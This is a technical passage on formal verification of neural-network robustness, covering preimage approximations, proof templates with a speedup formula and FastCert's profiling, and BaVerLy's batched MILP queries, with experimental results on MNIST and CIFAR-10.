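The largest possible template at a layer is the set of all values that lead to an acceptable output. Mathematicians call this the preimage of the acceptable outputs under the tail. Computing it exactly is intractable in high dimensions, but any inner approximation, meaning a set that lies wholly inside the preimage, is a valid template. (An outer approximation also contains values that violate the property, so it isn't.)

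Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, compute inner approximations with the same backward bounds that CROWN uses. They start with a box of inputs and write the property as quantities that must not be negative, such as the score of class 7 minus the score of each other class. The backward pass gives a linear lower bound Ax + b on these quantities, so every x in the box with Ax + b ≥ 0 provably satisfies the property.

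For example, let z lie between −1 and 1, let the output be 0.5 − ReLU(z), and require the output to be nonnegative. The true preimage is all z up to 0.5. Over the full range of z, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the output is at least −z/2, and the inner approximation contains only z up to 0. Splitting the neuron recovers the rest. When the neuron is off, the output is 0.5, so every z up to 0 qualifies. When it is on, the output is 0.5 − z, which adds the values from 0 to 0.5.

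*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) proposed splitting on hidden neurons in this way. *PREMAP* (2024) extended the approach to both inner and outer approximations. The version by Björklund and colleagues uses random sampling to estimate how much of the preimage each piece still misses, splits the piece with the largest gap, and adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make the approximation as large as possible. The user can stop at any time and keep a valid result.

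All this work computes preimages in the input space, but a tool could run the same procedure on the tail alone, starting from a box at the template layer. For a digit classifier, one backward pass would give a box with nine cuts, one for each wrong digit. Sprecher and colleagues build the same kind of template with repeated MILP calls and counterexamples. The backward pass would need training images only to choose the starting box. A large starting box makes the bounds loose and can leave the approximation empty.

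Splitting would help templates less than it helps preimages, because it divides the approximation into separate pieces and a query matches only if its whole state lies in one of them. In the example, a query whose z ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 lies inside the preimage but spans both pieces, so testing one piece at a time would miss it.

Björklund and colleagues report that their tool was at least ten times as fast as the earlier one on control tasks. For patch attacks on images, it finished about three times as many of the harder cases within the time limit. Both gains are in computing an approximation for one given region. The researchers did not measure how much time a stored approximation would save on later queries, so the argument for using preimages as templates is still only geometric.

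## Deciding whether templates will save time

In published experiments, templates have made verification up to 2.9 times as fast on one network and up to 14% slower on another. A user can't tell from the network's size or accuracy whether to expect a speedup or a slowdown. Das and colleagues started from a formula for the speedup and looked for a way to predict the result before the main run.

### A formula for the speedup

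Fischer and colleagues had already split the running time into four parts: building the templates, pushing each query to the template layer, testing its state against the templates, and running the tail if nothing matches. Das and colleagues write these parts in terms of a few quantities:

- L is the number of layers and k is the template layer.
- r is the number of queries about one image and m is the number of templates.
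- ν is the time the verifier takes to push one query through one layer, so an ordinary query takes Lν.
- λ is the time to build one template, counted in ordinary queries.
- η is the time to test one query's state against one template.
- ρ is the match rate at layer k.

Without templates, r queries take rLν. With templates, building them takes λmLν. Each query then takes kν to reach the template layer and ηm for the tests, and the share 1 − ρ that doesn't match takes another (L − k)ν for the tail. The total is

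λmLν + r(kν + ηm + (1 − ρ)(L − k)ν).

Dividing rLν by this total gives the speedup:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

The terms λm/r and ηm/(Lν) are the overheads for building and testing, each as a share of the time without templates. The subtracted term is the saving, because a match skips L − k of the L layers. Templates save time when the saving is larger than the overheads, which means that the match rate has to exceed

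ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).

For a worked example, take the seven-layer MNIST network with one template at layer 2. Each image has 729 patch queries, and 85.6% of them matched. Assume that building the template takes as long as 20 ordinary queries and that testing a query takes 2% of an ordinary query's time. Both values are close to what the 2022 timings imply. The denominator is then

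1 + 20/729 + 0.02 − 0.856 × 5/7 ≈ 0.436,

so S is about 2.3. The break-even match rate is about 6.6%, or 49 of the 729 queries. If every query matched and the overheads were zero, S would reach its ceiling of L/k = 3.5, because every query still has to pass through the first two layers.

With only 20 queries instead of 729, building the template takes as long as verifying all the queries without it. S falls to 0.71, so the run takes 41% longer than it would without templates. Breaking even would require a match rate of 143%, which is impossible. At a match rate of 85.6%, this template needs at least 34 queries to save time.

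The measured speedup at layer 2 was 1.83, well below the 2.3 the formula predicts. The formula assumes that all layers take equally long, which accounts for about half of the extra running time. Fischer and colleagues' timings imply that the first two layers take about 34% of a query's time on this network, compared with 29% if the layers were equal. Correcting for this brings the prediction down to about 2.0. The rest of the extra time may come from the queries that miss. They probably have wider states with more unstable neurons, and DeepZ adds a noise term for each unstable neuron, so their tails would take longer than average.

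The same assumed overheads give a prediction for every layer:

| Template layer | Match rate | Break-even match rate | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 5.5% | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 6.6% | 2.29 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 8.3% | 1.96 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 11.1% | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 95.7% | 33.2% | 1.10 | – |

The predictions are all too high, but they rank the layers correctly, so a user can still use them to choose one. They also show that a high match rate deep in the network saves little time. At layer 6, 95.7% of queries match, but the job takes only 9% less time.

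The formula also gives the time that an extra template adds. With 729 queries, each one adds about 4.7% of the original running time. To break even, a second template at layer 2 therefore has to match queries that the first one missed, amounting to 6.6% of all queries. With 75,000 queries, building the template takes a very small share of the running time, and 2.8% is enough.

### Scattered instability

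The formula takes the match rate as given. Containment requires a template to leave unstable every neuron that is unstable in any query it matches. Das and colleagues start from this limit to explain why the match rate is high for some networks and close to zero for others.

A template must leave a neuron unstable if that neuron is unstable in any query the template matches. This does no harm if the same neurons are unstable each time. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each query leaves 10 of them unstable. If these are always the same 10, a template for all the queries needs only 10 unstable neurons. If each query has its own random 10, a template that matches 50 queries needs about 185. With that many unstable neurons, the verifier probably can't prove the template, even though it can prove each query easily.

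Using more templates, each matching fewer queries, doesn't help much, because the user has to build and test all of them. More exact templates don't help much either, because they take longer to prove and compare. Das and colleagues conclude that templates are very unlikely to save time when instability is scattered in this way.

(In principle, a neuron could be stable in every query and still unstable in the template, if some queries have it always on and others always off. Das and colleagues saw no such case.)

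To measure the scatter, they define joint stability at a level p as the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a share p of the queries. In a layer of five neurons, for example, five queries might each leave one neuron unstable. If it is the same neuron every time, the other four are stable in all the queries, so joint stability is 80% at every level up to p = 100%. If it is a different neuron each time, every neuron is stable in four of the five queries, so joint stability is 100% up to p = 80% and zero above that. A template for all five queries would then have no stable neurons, compared with four in the first case.

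The drop also shows how much a template that matches fewer queries could achieve. A neuron that is stable in a template is stable in every query that matches it, so a template that matches 70% of the queries can have no more stable neurons than the joint stability at p = 70%. If the curve stays high up to 70% and then drops sharply, it rules out a template for nearly all the queries, but a template for 70% of them may still work.

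Joint stability is necessary but not sufficient, because it only counts neurons whose ranges avoid zero, regardless of where those ranges lie. Two queries can have the same stable neurons, but if those neurons range from 1 to 2 in one query and from 5 to 6 in the other, a template for one would not cover the other.

### How match rates vary

Das and colleagues measured joint stability and match rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100 images per network. For each data set, they trained six networks that differed only in training method, each with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. Standard training fits the data. PGD training adds altered images that a search found to be especially damaging, without proving anything about them. The other four methods train for robustness that a verifier can prove. SABR computes bounds over small, selected parts of the perturbation region, and TAPS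 combines bounds with a PGD-style search. CURE targets several kinds of perturbation at once, and CertifiedPatchDefense targets patches.

The queries came from three kinds of perturbation. The first let between 1 and 30 random pixels take any value, with 1,000 such queries per image. The second was a 2×2 patch at every position. The third, used only on MNIST, was the same combination of small rotations, contrast changes and brightness changes that Fischer and colleagues had used. Das and colleagues ran every query through the network with DeepZ and, at every layer, compared the query's state with a single template from an ε region around the image.

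In the first layer, joint stability usually fell quickly as p rose, and very few queries matched. Joint stability and match rates were both higher in later layers, and Fischer and colleagues also found this for match rates. The pattern held for all three kinds of perturbation.

Training strongly affected match rates, which were generally lower on networks with standard or PGD training than on the four networks trained for provable robustness. This gap was widest in the early layers on MNIST but persisted through the whole network on CIFAR-10. The provably robust networks also differed from each other. At layer 2 on MNIST, roughly 80% of few-pixel queries matched on the TAPS network, compared with fewer than 60% on the CertifiedPatchDefense network. The TAPS and SABR networks had some first-layer matches on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10.

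Das and colleagues suggest that training for provable robustness makes a network rely on features that change little under perturbation. Another possible cause is that such training switches neurons off. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) showed that training with interval bounds pushes neurons towards being always off, since these have the tightest bounds. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that on unaltered MNIST images, TAPS training at ε = 0.1 leaves even fewer neurons on than plain interval training. An always-off neuron outputs exactly zero after the ReLU, so one that is always off in both query and template can't cause a miss. The joint stability figures don't show how much this contributes, because they count always-on and always-off neurons together.

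The CURE network for MNIST shows why the whole curve matters. Its joint stability dropped at the strictest levels, so one template was unlikely to match nearly all queries. But joint stability was still high at the levels that mattered for a less general template, and 60–80% of queries matched from layer 2 onwards.

On the two CIFAR-10 networks with standard and PGD training, joint stability was high in the early layers but few queries matched a template, and the same happened with patches. The stable neurons were mostly the same from query to query, but their ranges apparently were not close enough for one template to contain them. Das and colleagues think that early layers haven't yet distilled the image into features that vary little, and that this takes longer for photographs than for digits. A user who measured only joint stability on these networks would have expected templates to work.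 Low joint stability is therefore a safer reason to give up on templates than high joint stability is to build them.

### Profiling before the main run

Testing a few hundred queries against a template is a quick way to estimate the match rate. FastCert, a tool by Das and colleagues, does this for each image before verifying the full set of queries.

1. It lists the candidate layers, which are those where the break-even match rate is at most 100% for at least one number of templates.
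2. At each candidate layer it builds sets of one, two and four templates, each template coming from an ε region over a different part of the image.
3. It draws 200 random few-pixel queries on the image, pushes them to the layer and counts how many match each set.
4. It compares each match rate with the break-even rate for that layer and number of templates. If several sets at one layer pass, it keeps the one with the highest match rate.
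5. It verifies all the queries with the sets it has kept, which may sit at several layers. If no set has passed, it runs the ordinary verifier without templates.

On one MNIST image, for example, FastCert chose two templates each at layers 2 and 3 and one each at layers 4 and 5.

A sample of 200 queries is enough for most of these decisions. At that size, sampling error is typically about two percentage points for an estimate near the 6.6% threshold in the worked example, and about three and a half for one near 50%. Das and colleagues tried samples of 10 to 600 queries and found that the estimates stabilized once the sample reached about 200. The match rate was usually far enough from the threshold that a larger sample would not have changed the decision. The main exception was the first layer of one MNIST network with two templates, where the estimate stayed very close to the threshold even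 with 600 queries.

The sampled queries also have to resemble the real ones. When Das and colleagues chose the sample size, their queries changed between 5 and 20 random pixels. Covering-based tools may produce queries that change 100 pixels or more. Wider regions match less often, so sampling only small ones would overstate the match rate.

Step 4 also has a weakness, because the set with the highest match rate isn't always the fastest. Suppose that at layer 2 of the seven-layer network, one template matches 85.6% of 75,000 queries and two templates match 87%. Both sets pass easily, and FastCert keeps the one with two templates. But if testing each template takes 2% of a query's time, the formula predicts a speedup of 2.45 with one template and 2.39 with two. Although the loss is small here, choosing the set with the highest predicted speedup would avoid it without new measurements.

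Profiling is worthwhile only for large jobs. If a template takes as long to build as 20 queries take to verify, building seven templates at each of five layers takes as long as 700 queries, and the 200 samples add to that. Profiling would add about 1% to a job of 75,000 queries. For 729 patch positions, it would take longer than verifying all of them without templates, although a tool could reduce the work by sharing the search for ε between layers.

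### Results on 750,000 queries per network

Das and colleagues tested FastCert on few-pixel queries from Calzone and CoVerD, the two covering-based verifiers, set up for attacks on three pixels. They used ten images per network and up to 75,000 queries per image. For each of the two data sets, they used five fully connected networks with 1,400 to 4,500 neurons and one convolutional network with 8,448. They ran every combination of network and query generator with two verifiers, DeepZ and a plain box verifier, for a total of 48 runs. In each run, they compared FastCert with using no templates and with the policy from earlier work of always placing one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3.

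The next table shows the 12 runs with Calzone's queries and DeepZ. "Fixed" is the earlier policy, and speedups are relative to no templates. The match rates must be shares of the queries DeepZ could prove, because some are larger than the share of all queries proved.

| Network | Queries proved | Matched, fixed | Matched, FastCert | Speedup, fixed | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch-certified, medium | 92.4% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 1.28 | 1.41 |
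| MNIST, patch-certified, large | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, patch-certified, convolutional | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, standard | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, patch-certified, medium | 97.6% | 43.1% | 60.9% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, patch-certified, large | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
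| CIFAR-10, patch-certified, convolutional | 85.3% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Over 48 runs, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. It was faster in 46 runs, tied in one and slightly slower in one. Das and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for this difference, but the test treats the runs as independent even though they come from only 12 networks. The largest speedup over no templates was 2.10, on the large patch-certified MNIST network.

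The published times add up to about 70 hours without templates, 66 hours with the fixed policy and 59 hours with FastCert. The fixed policy, which places templates at layers 2 and 3 everywhere, therefore saved about 6% of the time, and FastCert, which chooses the placement for each image, saved about 16%. These totals depend heavily on which networks are included. Das and colleagues left out networks trained with SABR and TAPS because the verifiers could prove far fewer of the covering-based queries on them. Those two training methods had given some of the highest match rates with random queries on MNIST.

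On the PGD network for MNIST, almost nothing matched at layers 2 and 3, so the fixed policy made the run slower. FastCert found later layers where 88.7% of the provable queries matched. But the speedup was only 1.17, because a match that late skips little of the network. After overheads, each match saved on average less than a fifth of the time an ordinary query takes.

Training method alone is not enough to decide whether templates will save time. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, FastCert with DeepZ matched 90.2% and none of the provable queries, respectively. With the box verifier it matched none on either network, even though that verifier could prove 89.7% of the MNIST queries. The box templates probably failed because boxes are very loose on networks without robust training, so the verifier can prove only a tiny ε when every pixel may change. The resulting template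 is then too small to contain the state of a query that changes a few pixels completely.

### Avoiding slowdowns

The fixed policy was slower than using no templates in 19 of the 48 runs, by 10.1% on average and 14% at worst. Many of these runs had no matches, so their entire slowdown was overhead. With 75,000 queries per image, building the two templates adds almost no time per query, so the overhead came mainly from the containment tests. A slowdown of around 10% with two template layers suggests that each test took closer to 5% of a query's time than the 2% assumed in the worked example.

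FastCert was slower than no templates in seven runs, by 1.6% on average and 4% at worst. The two averages cover different sets of runs. In the other 12 runs where the fixed policy lost time, FastCert broke even in three and was faster than no templates in nine, because it found a layer that worked. Its losses come from building and testing templates during profiling, after which it verifies the queries without them.

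### Where the formula and the tests fall short

Templates saved very little time on convolutional networks, where queries match only in the linear layers near the end. However FastCert placed the templates, its best speedup on these networks was 1.08×. In one run with the box verifier, 91.7% of the provable CIFAR-10 queries matched, but the speedup was 1.01×.

The formula doesn't capture this problem because it treats every layer as taking the same time. Suppose a seven-layer network has three convolutional layers that take 90% of the time and four linear layers that share the remaining 10% equally. With a template after the first linear layer, a match skips three sevenths of the work according to the formula, but only 7.5% in practice. If the overheads are 2% of the running time, the formula puts the break-even match rate at about 5%, when it is really 27%. FastCert would therefore keep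 a template that matched 15% of queries, even though it would slow the run down. The one run in which FastCert lost to the fixed policy was on a convolutional network, where such errors are most likely. Das and colleagues mention a layer-aware cost model as a possible improvement, which would only require replacing (L − k)/L in the formula with the measured share of time that the tail takes.

Das and colleagues also timed only part of a complete few-pixel verifier. To isolate the effect of templates, they switched off the exact solver that Calzone and CoVerD use for the smallest blocks. In a full run, templates speed up only the incomplete verification. If the exact solver took half of the total time, a speedup of 2.10 on the rest would become about 1.35 overall.

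The tests also used different incomplete verifiers, DeepZ and boxes, whereas Calzone and CoVerD use GPUPoly, which propagates linear bounds. Das and colleagues also tried DeepPoly, a polyhedron verifier, but left it out of the comparison because it took about eight times as long as DeepZ on one MNIST network.

Few-pixel verifiers have also gained more from better bounds than from templates. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made CoVerD about three times as fast on its hardest benchmarks by allowing only t pixels to change in each block, and Deng and colleagues have since verified many more cases than that version at t = 5. The FastCert tests used the older CoVerD, which lets every pixel in a block change. The newer regions are smaller, so their states might match templates more often. But both newer tools get their precision by tracing bounds back to the input, and a box at a middle layer discards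 the links to the input that this requires.

Das and colleagues also worked with one image at a time. Each image has its own templates and profile, so FastCert saves no time for someone who has thousands of images and one query about each. Das and colleagues suggest sharing across several inputs as future work.

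## Verifying several inputs in one joint query

A user who computes certified accuracy has all the test images before the first query starts, so a tool can check several of them in one query instead of preparing templates from training images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, BaVerLy, does this with a complete verifier.

BaVerLy extends MIPVerify, a 2019 verifier that checks one image at a time by passing the whole network to a MILP solver. Unless a shortcut applies, MIPVerify solves two optimisation problems for each neuron to find the lowest and highest input it can receive. Then it searches for a misclassified image in the ε region. Both stages are slow, and verifying similar images repeats much of the work.

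### Why the images can't be merged at the input

The simplest joint query would enclose the ε regions of two images in one box and try to prove that every image in the box has the same class. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour in the test set. The closest pair differs by 0.33, and most pairs are much further apart.

The main experiments on MNIST use ε between 0.03 and 0.1. At ε = 0.03, each pixel ranges over an interval of width 0.06, but a box around both regions of the closest pair needs an interval of width 0.39 for at least one pixel. This box also contains every image that takes some pixels from one image of the pair and the rest from the other, and many of these look like neither digit.

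One experiment tested this kind of merging with a variant of BaVerLy that draws the box at the input. Given 100 images of the digit 0, a small convolutional network, ε = 0.05 and ten hours, the variant got through about 75 images and proved one or two of them robust. The normal version settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.36 hours and proved 95 robust. Part of the gap comes from a second difference between the versions. The variant could not identify which image had caused a failure, so it could not save the rest of the batch.

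### A union of boxes at a middle layer

BaVerLy merges the images later, at a split layer ℓ, where images of the same class tend to be more alike. For a batch of k images with the same correct class, it works as follows.

1. It computes the range of every neuron up to layer ℓ for each image's ε region separately. This gives k boxes at layer ℓ.
2. It writes a single MILP for the remaining layers, whose input may lie in any one of the k boxes.
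3. If the solver finds no violation, all k images are robust.
4. If it finds one, the solution shows which image's box the violating point lies in. BaVerLy checks that image alone, through the whole network, reusing the ranges from step 1.
5. It removes that image from the batch and lets the solver continue with the others until no violation remains.

Step 2 has to express "in box 1 or in box 2 or ...", which linear constraints can't do on their own. BaVerLy adds one binary variable Iⱼ per image. Let [lⱼ, uⱼ] be the range of some neuron z at layer ℓ for image j, and let M be the largest of the uⱼ. The constraints are

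I₁ + … + Iₖ = 1,

z ≥ lⱼIⱼ for every j,

z ≤ uⱼIⱼ + M(1 − Iⱼ) for every j.

Exactly one Iⱼ equals 1. For that image, the constraints reduce to lⱼ ≤ z ≤ uⱼ. For every other image, they become 0 ≤ z ≤ M, which excludes nothing because ReLU outputs are never negative. Each neuron has its own copy of the last two constraints, but all neurons share the same Iⱼ.

The small worked network, with margin h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, shows why the sharing matters. Two of its regions had the hidden-layer boxes [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [1.5, 2.5] × [1, 2]. For h₁ the intervals are 0 to 1 and 1.5 to 2.5, so M is 2.5 and the constraints are

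h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ 1.5I₂, h₁ ≤ I₁ + 2.5(1 − I₁), h₁ ≤ 2.5.

Setting I₁ = 1 restricts h₁ to between 0 and 1, and setting I₂ = 1 restricts it to between 1.5 and 2.5, so h₁ cannot take a value such as 1.2. The same variables restrict h₂ to between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2.

Verification with one box around both regions failed earlier at the corner h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2. The union of the regions excludes that corner because h₁ = 0 requires I₁ = 1, which keeps h₂ at or below 1. The margin is at least 0.5 in the first box and at least 1 in the second, so one query verifies both regions without the cuts that a template would need.

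If we add a region D whose hidden-layer box is [0, 3] × [0, 2], the solver returns h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2 with I₃ = 1, because this box contains the bad corner. BaVerLy then checks D alone through the whole network and finds that the true margin never falls below 1.5. The violation was spurious, so BaVerLy records D as robust, fixes I₃ at 0 and resumes the search, which finds no violation in the other two boxes.

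The final answers are the same as MIPVerify's. If the joint query has no solution, every value that any of the images can produce at layer ℓ leads to the right class. If it has a solution, a complete verifier gives the final answer for the suspected image. Splitting the rest of the batch into smaller groups would not have verified the suspected image, because the violating point lies in that image's own box regardless of the other images.

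### What a bad group costs

The encoding of the later layers is exact, so grouping two very different images can't make a safe box look unsafe. It can make the query much slower, because merging turns stable neurons into unstable ones. Suppose a neuron after the split layer has inputs between 1 and 2 for one image and between −2 and −1 for another. It is stable for each image, but its range over the union is −2 to 2, so the solver needs an on/off variable for it.

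As a rough illustration, take four images, each with 10 unstable neurons up to the split layer and 20 after it. Each image has up to 2³⁰ combinations of on/off settings, so four separate queries have up to 2³². If the same 20 neurons are unstable for all four images, the joint query has 4 × 2²⁰ = 2²² combinations, about a thousand times fewer. The separate work before the split adds only 4 × 2¹⁰. But each additional neuron that merging makes unstable doubles the joint query's count. With ten extra neurons, the joint and separate counts are about equal, and with 15 the joint query has 32 times as many combinations.

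Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen give a worst-case formula of the same form, in which every image that needs its own check adds a term exponential in the size of the whole network. Real solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, so the gains and losses are less extreme in practice.

### Finding images that belong together

To group images, BaVerLy runs each unperturbed image through the network once and records which ReLUs are on as a list of zeros and ones, called the image's activation pattern. The distance between two images is the Hamming distance between their patterns, which is the number of neurons whose settings differ. Comparing the unstable neurons of all the ε regions would be ideal, but finding those neurons takes most of the work that BaVerLy is meant to save.

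Each differing neuron must be unstable in any region that contains both images, so the Hamming distance gives a quick estimate of how many neurons would become unstable after merging. It is only an estimate because a differing neuron may already be unstable for one of the images, and because the distance also counts neurons before the split layer, which the joint query never merges.

BaVerLy then builds a tree by hierarchical clustering. It starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, where the distance between clusters is the largest distance between any two of their members. To get a batch of up to k images, it walks down from the root to the first cluster with at most k members and removes that cluster from the tree. The batch can have fewer than k images, and the first cluster found isn't always the one with the most similar images.

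There is only modest evidence that this distance is the right one. On a CIFAR-10 network, with 100 images from each of three classes, BaVerLy took 64, 119 and 52 minutes with activation patterns. It took about 13% longer on average with SSIM and LPIPS, two standard measures of visual similarity. In another test, on batches of up to 16 images and a small MNIST network, the largest Hamming distance within a batch was a poor predictor of verification time. For images of the digit 1, batches with a distance of 70 took from one to nine minutes. Batch size was a better predictor, with batches of eight taking four to six minutes.

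### Adjusting the batch size during the run

Larger batches share more work but make more neurons unstable, and the best size depends on the network and on which images are left. BaVerLy treats choosing the batch size as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The reward for a batch is its velocity, the number of images proved jointly divided by the time the batch takes. In a worked example by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, a batch of five images takes 25 units of time and one image is not robust, so the velocity is 4/25 = 0.16. The next batch proves three images in 23 units, for a velocity of 0.13.

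The velocity excludes the time spent checking suspects individually, which makes sense because whether an image becomes a suspect depends on its own box and not on the batch size.

BaVerLy chooses batch sizes by Thompson sampling. For each size, it estimates the average velocity and the uncertainty of that average. Before each batch, it draws a random value from each estimate and picks the size with the best draw, with an adjustment that favours steady results. Sizes with few trials have more uncertain estimates, so they sometimes produce the best draw and get another trial. As results accumulate, BaVerLy picks the faster sizes more often.

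BaVerLy uses one estimate for each pair of neighbouring batch sizes and always requests the larger of the two. In the main experiments, it could therefore request only 2, 4, 6 or 8 images when the maximum batch size was eight, and only 2 or 4 when the maximum was four.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that learning the batch size gives an average 2.5-fold speedup over choosing random sizes of up to 16. On 980 images of the digit 0, learning the size cut the time from 640 to 143 minutes on one convolutional network, from 54 to 36 on another, and from 18 to 11 on a fully connected one. The average depends heavily on the first network, where large random batches were apparently very slow. A fixed size of 4 would have been a stronger baseline than random sizes. The test also used ε = 0.00001, about 400 times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so each region was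 almost a single point.

### Choosing the split layer

If BaVerLy splits the network late, it computes most of the layers separately for each image and shares little. An earlier split gives each box more layers in which to spread out, which can produce more spurious violations and so more separate checks. For convolutional networks, BaVerLy splits after the last convolutional layer. Ranges up to that layer are fairly quick to compute, since each neuron depends on only a few others.

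For fully connected networks, it tries every possible layer once, verifying a different random image each time, and keeps the layer with the shortest verification time. These images have to be verified anyway, so the trials aren't wasted. But with one image per layer, a layer may look fast only because its image was easy to verify.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared the choice with each fixed layer, using 50 images per digit on networks with five and six hidden layers of 100 neurons.

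| Network | Digit | Layer chosen | Time with chosen layer | Fastest fixed layer | Slowest fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0 | 1 | 2.98 h | 2.75 h (layer 1) | 4.62 h (layer 4) |
| 5 × 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.92 h | 2.71 h (layer 1) | 7.03 h (layer 4) |
| 5 × 100 | 2 | 1 | 2.93 h | 2.89 h (layer 1) | 3.63 h (layer 4) |
| 6 × 100 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 h | 2.72 h (layer 2) | 4.35 h (layer 5) |
| 6 × 100 | 1 | 3 | 6.28 h | 6.23 h (layer 3) | 10.69 h (layer 5) |
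| 6 × 100 | 2 | 1 | 5.08 h | 4.41 h (layer 3) | 5.38 h (layer 5) |

The trials picked the best layer in four of the six cases, and their choice was never more than about 40 minutes slower than the best. Always using layer 1 would have done nearly as well, except for the digit 1 on the deeper network, where it took 7.99 hours. Box templates rarely match at layer 1, but an early split can still work in a joint query because a union of boxes only has to contain the boxes it is built from.

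### Measured savings

The main experiment compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify on sets of 100 images, one set for each of the first four classes in each data set. Both tools ran on the same server processors and used the Gurobi solver with eight threads. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen trained the networks with PGD, so the proofs were harder than for certifiably trained networks. The table shows the total over the four sets for each network.

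| Network | ReLU neurons | ε | Robust / correctly classified | MIPVerify | BaVerLy | Speedup on single sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 0.03 | 390 / 395 | 118.3 h | 41.9 h | 2.6–3.4 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.05 | 349 / 378 | 8.3 h | 5.0 h | 1.4–2.4 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 349 / 381 | 57.2 h | 22.6 h | 1.5–4.1 |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 349 / 383 | 74.8 h | 32.5 h | 1.7–2.6 |
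| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 7,144 | 0.001 | 168 / 173 | 11.5 h | 5.5 h | 1.8–2.4 |

Over the 20 sets, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average. It did best on the digit 1 with the 5 × 100 network, cutting the time from 24 hours to 6. The CIFAR-10 result is the least informative for practice because an ε of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness step and the network classifies only 48% of images correctly.

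Savings tended to be larger where nearly every image was robust. On the 5 × 100 network, the speedup was 4.1 for the digit 1, where 96 of 100 images were robust, and 1.5 for the digit 2, where 79 of 90 were. An image that isn't robust always needs a separate check of the whole network, so batching it saves little. For the digit 3, at least half of the images that needed a separate check on each MNIST network were not robust. Their top two scores also tended to be close together. A tool could use the gap between those scores to leave out images that are likely to fail before forming a batch, though BaVerLy doesn't.

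The difference between the two convolutional MNIST networks probably comes from the amount of work after the split. ConvSmall has only 100 ReLU neurons in its fully connected part, whereas ConvMed has 1,000, so ConvMed has more work that can be shared.

Smaller sets of images gain less. The speedups of 1.4 to 2.6 mentioned earlier, on the first 100 test images, came from groups drawn from only about ten images per class. In a test that again used ε = 0.00001, going from 10 to 100 images of one class halved the time per image, and going from 10 to 1,000 cut it by a factor of up to 4.

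These speedups combine the effects of two things BaVerLy does: joining images and splitting each query into an early part and a late part. The split may save time even for a single image. The published tests don't include batches of one, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from sharing.

### The missing comparison

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen timed BaVerLy only against MIPVerify. They did not compare it with any GPU branch-and-bound tool, such as α,β-CROWN, the kind of tool that someone with a large test set would probably use.

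*Beta-CROWN* gives a rough idea of the gap. In 2021 it reported average times on MNIST networks that were also called ConvSmall and 5 × 100 but differed from BaVerLy's. On ConvSmall, its branch-and-bound verifier took 7 seconds per image and proved 72.7% of the images robust, which left almost none undecided because attacks showed that at most 73.2% could be robust. BaVerLy averaged 48 seconds per image on its own ConvSmall at ε = 0.05, and 13 minutes at ε = 0.1. On 5 × 100 the times were closer, at 102 seconds for the *Beta-CROWN* verifier and about 210 for BaVerLy, but the *Beta-CROWN* verifier left up to 14% of images undecided. The weights, values of ε and hardware all differed, so only a direct test could settle which is faster.

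Joint queries would probably save less computation in a GPU tool that uses bound propagation than in MIPVerify. MIPVerify computes neuron ranges by solving optimisation problems, and joining images avoids many of these in the later layers. Bound propagation computes the ranges in a few matrix operations and already handles many queries in parallel. It would also have to bound the union of the input regions with linear functions. If those bounds were too loose, the natural remedy would be to split on the variables Iⱼ, which would bring back one query per image.

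Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen suggest using the method for other families, such as the slices of a brightness or rotation range, which would replace the images in the batch. They have not tested this.

### Properties that link several inputs

A joint query in BaVerLy settles several independent questions at once. Relational properties concern several inputs together, and verifying each input separately can't settle them. The standard example is robustness to a universal perturbation, a single change that an attacker adds to many images, for instance through a sticker on a camera lens.

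Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, describe the basic difficulty, which is that two images can each have a perturbation that fools the network even when no single perturbation fools it on both. Suppose the perturbation is a number d between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margins on the two images are 0.05 − d and 0.05 + d. Then d = 0.1 fools the network on the first image, and d = −0.1 fools it on the second. But the margins always add up to 0.1, so at least one is positive for every d.

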